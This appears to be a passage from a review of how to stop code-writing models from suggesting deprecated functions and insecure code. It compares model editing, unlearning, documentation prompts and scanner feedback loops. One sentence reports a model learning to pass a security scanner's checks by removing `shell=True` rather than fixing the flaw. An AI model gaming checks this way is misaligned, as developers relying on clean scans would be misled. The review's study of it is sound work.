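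Model editing instead alters selected parameters so that the model gives a new answer to one question, ideally without affecting anything else. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, tested ten editing methods on three small open models, using prompts for which each model had consistently chosen a deprecated function. Methods designed to edit facts, such as the name of a president, did poorly. Lin and colleagues think this is because such a fact has a clear subject and answer, while many different pieces of code can lead to the same function call.

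AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts some parts of the model more than others, was the most successful of the ten, but it changed about half of the model's choices in unrelated code. Lin and colleagues therefore measured how strongly each layer affected the model's predictions for each function. They edited only the layers that mattered for the function in question and left alone those that mattered for every function, since these probably held general knowledge. The table compares this improved version with ReplaceAPI, giving the range across the three models.

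| Measure | ReplaceAPI | Improved model editing |
|---|---|---|
| Current function used on the original prompt | 98% | 98–99% |
| Current function used when the prompt is reworded | 66–84% | 82–93% |
| Current function used in different code that needs it | 97–98% | 74–84% |
| Entire line matches the human-written one in that different code | 14–23% | 10–21% |
| Function choice unchanged in unrelated code | 86–99% | 80–88% |

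Lin and colleagues conclude that editing is better than replacement at getting the whole call right, including its inputs, but this held only on the prompt they used for the edit. On that prompt, 64% to 92% of the edited models' lines matched the human-written ones exactly, compared with 13% to 23% for ReplaceAPI, but the edit had trained the models on that very line. In different code that needed the same function, ReplaceAPI did slightly better on all three models. The edited models seem to have learned the new name reasonably well, but there is little evidence that they learned how to use the function.

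Editing also had more side effects than ReplaceAPI. Compared with the unedited models, it changed an extra 6% to 14% of function choices in unrelated code, while ReplaceAPI changed almost none. The researchers picked unrelated code that looked similar to the edited prompt, so editing probably changes fewer choices elsewhere, and a different choice isn't necessarily a worse one. Each edit took an average of only 3.8 seconds on a consumer graphics card. But the published figures are for single edits, and keeping a model current with even a few libraries would take hundreds.

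Both methods treat the current replacement as the right answer, but Liu and colleagues point out that programmers often have other options. In their example, a model had to check whether an object was close to its goal. Of its five attempts, one used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used the replacement, and three used different functions to solve the problem. An edit that promotes the replacement could make the model less likely to use those other functions.

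Unlearning lowers the probability of the deprecated call without specifying what should take its place. Liu and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on three small models and found the best balance with one called Gradient Difference. It trains the model to reduce this quantity:

```
loss on code to keep − loss on code to forget
```

Gradient Difference trains the model to minimize a loss with two parts. The first preserves the model's ability to predict ordinary code. The second makes the deprecated call less likely, because the total loss falls as the loss on that call rises. Simpler methods that only made the deprecated call less likely suppressed it strongly but did more damage to other output. Some gentler methods preserved other output better but left more of the deprecated calls in place. Gradient Difference suppressed the calls effectively and kept more of the model's general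 coding ability, though it was less effective on functions deprecated after the model's training cutoff.

Unlearning a deprecated function is a poor fit for developers who still need it. Mahmud and colleagues found that Android developers commonly keep both versions of a call, with a check that runs the new one on recent phones and the deprecated one on older phones. A model that had thoroughly unlearned the deprecated call might be less able to write the code for older phones.

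### Whether models follow current documentation

Putting current documentation in the prompt avoids this problem, because each user can supply the documentation for their own version. This works only if the model follows the documentation when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested this with 270 changes to eight Python libraries. They used only versions released after December 2023, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the changes in training. The 11 models were GPT-4o mini and several sizes of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and DeepSeek-R1. Each had to write a short program demonstrating the changed function.

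When the prompt contained only a brief description of the change, 75% of the programs used the new function in some form. Of those, 43% ran successfully. Multiplying the two averages suggests that about 32% of all the programs used the new function and ran. Adding the full documentation, including the function's inputs and usage notes, raised the share that ran from 43% to 66%. The test was easy in one respect, because the prompt named the function and the model didn't have to work out that it needed it.

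Ashik and colleagues present the results as a conflict between the documentation and the models' memory, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Only 45 of the 270 changes were deprecations, while 97 were new functions, which had no older version for the models to remember. When a program failed to use the change at all, the most common reason was that it left the function out (42% of these failures); only 16% called the old function. Many of the programs that did use the new function but crashed had given it the wrong inputs. These errors look more like difficulty with an unfamiliar function than continued use of an old one.

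Asking the models to reason before writing code, or to check it against the documentation afterward, raised the share of programs that ran by about 11 percentage points. Checking afterward helped more. All of the models are now old, and newer ones may follow documentation more reliably.

The form of the guidance can matter as well. Mahmud and colleagues studied 4,336 examples of Android developers replacing deprecated calls and sorted them into six patterns, such as converting a value to a new type. Adding the relevant pattern to a model's prompt raised the number of correct updates from 139 to 147 out of 156. The model was already right 89% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers also gave it the right pattern for each task, whereas a real tool would have to work it out from the old and new functions.

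### Sending errors back to the model

A developer can also let the model write code without restrictions and then check the result. In a feedback loop, a program scans or tests the code, sends any problems back to the model and repeats the check on the revised version. The loop ends when the check finds no problems or the model reaches the limit on attempts.

Fu and colleagues gave GitHub's Copilot Chat the CodeQL warnings for flawed code that Copilot had written. According to *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, this fixed up to 55.5% of the weaknesses. The same paper cites a study by Yan and colleagues in which models looked for flaws in their own code and tried to fix them, which improved security by up to 28%. The two studies used different tasks, so CodeQL's warnings may not explain the difference in results.

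One condition in the SOSecure experiment is a closer comparison, because it gave the model a short version of what an analyser might report. Naming the type of flaw, without describing it, increased repairs from 26 to 31 of 53 on SALLM and from 90 to 110 of 240 on LMSYS-Chat. A real warning would also give the line number and an explanation, which might help more.

However, wrong information can do harm. On LLMSecEval, the model was also told to look for a named flaw in Python programs in which CodeQL had found no flaws. It introduced a new flaw in about 8% of them, apparently two of 26. It introduced none when it was given forum discussions or simply asked to review the code. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a scanner's false alarms could lead a model to add flaws, as well as waste a developer's time.

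The larger problem is the flaws that the scanner misses. Suppose a model writes 100 flawed programs. If a scanner catches 79% of them, as CyberSecEval's analyser did in the manual check cited earlier, and the model repairs 55.5% of those, it fixes about 44 programs. Another 35 still have a warning that a developer can act on. The remaining 21 never had a warning, and a developer who sees a clean scan has less reason to look at them closely. More repair attempts could reduce the 35, but only a better scanner or a different kind of check would help with the 21.

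The model may also learn to pass the scanner's checks, as it did by removing `shell=True`. Rashidi's repair tests and Kadam's review point to the same problem.

Running the program gives better feedback. On GitChameleon, the test of code for specific library versions, models did much better after seeing the error from a failed test. For security, the equivalent of a failed test is a successful attack. Akhoundali and colleagues checked GPT-4's patches for the vulnerable file servers this way, and most of them blocked the attack. But they were testing for one known flaw, while a developer with a new program doesn't know which attacks to try. To catch deprecated functions that still work, the developer would also have to treat deprecation warnings as errors.

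### Comparing the remedies

Only the ReplaceAPI and model editing rows below come from the same test, so readers can't use the percentages to rank all the remedies.

| Remedy | What it needs | Measured effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-tuning | Access to the model's parameters and a large set of secure code | Programs that compile without an alarm rose from 67% to 81% (CodeGen2 16B) | Often harmful at temperature 0 |
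| Fine-tuning on 54 examples per language | Access to the parameters, or a fine-tuning service | 65% fewer programs with a weakness | Tests passed fell from 91% to 85% |
| SOSecure | A searchable copy of forum discussions | Repairs rose from 49% to 72% on SALLM | Some comments are outdated |
| ReplaceAPI | A list of old and new functions | Current function used in 97–98% of new cases | Delays the model's suggestions |
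| Model editing | Access to the parameters and one edit per correction | Current function used in 74–84% of the same cases | Changes unrelated output |
| Unlearning | Access to the parameters and examples of code to forget and keep | Gradient Difference gave the best balance of eight methods | Weaker on recent deprecations |
| Full documentation | The right pages for the user's version | Programs that ran, among those using the new function, rose from 43% to 66% | A third still fail |
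| CodeQL warnings | A scanner and another request to the model | Up to 55.5% of weaknesses fixed | Depends on what the scanner can find |

Changing the model makes more sense for correcting insecure code than for updating library calls. Joining a visitor's input to an SQL query is wrong for everybody, so training the model to use the safe form helps all its users and stays useful for years. The right library function depends on which version each user has installed. An edited model would suggest the new function even to someone whose old project can't use it, whereas documentation in the prompt can differ for each user.

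A coding agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps using other programs, could combine several of these remedies. It could read the documentation for the installed version, write the code, run its tests and then scan it for security flaws. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* proposes a repair loop with a static analyser as future work. The GitChameleon results suggest that running the code would help an agent more than looking things up. None of the experiments described here gave an agent both current documentation and a security scanner, so they can't show whether the gains would add up or whether both would mostly help with the same easy flaws.
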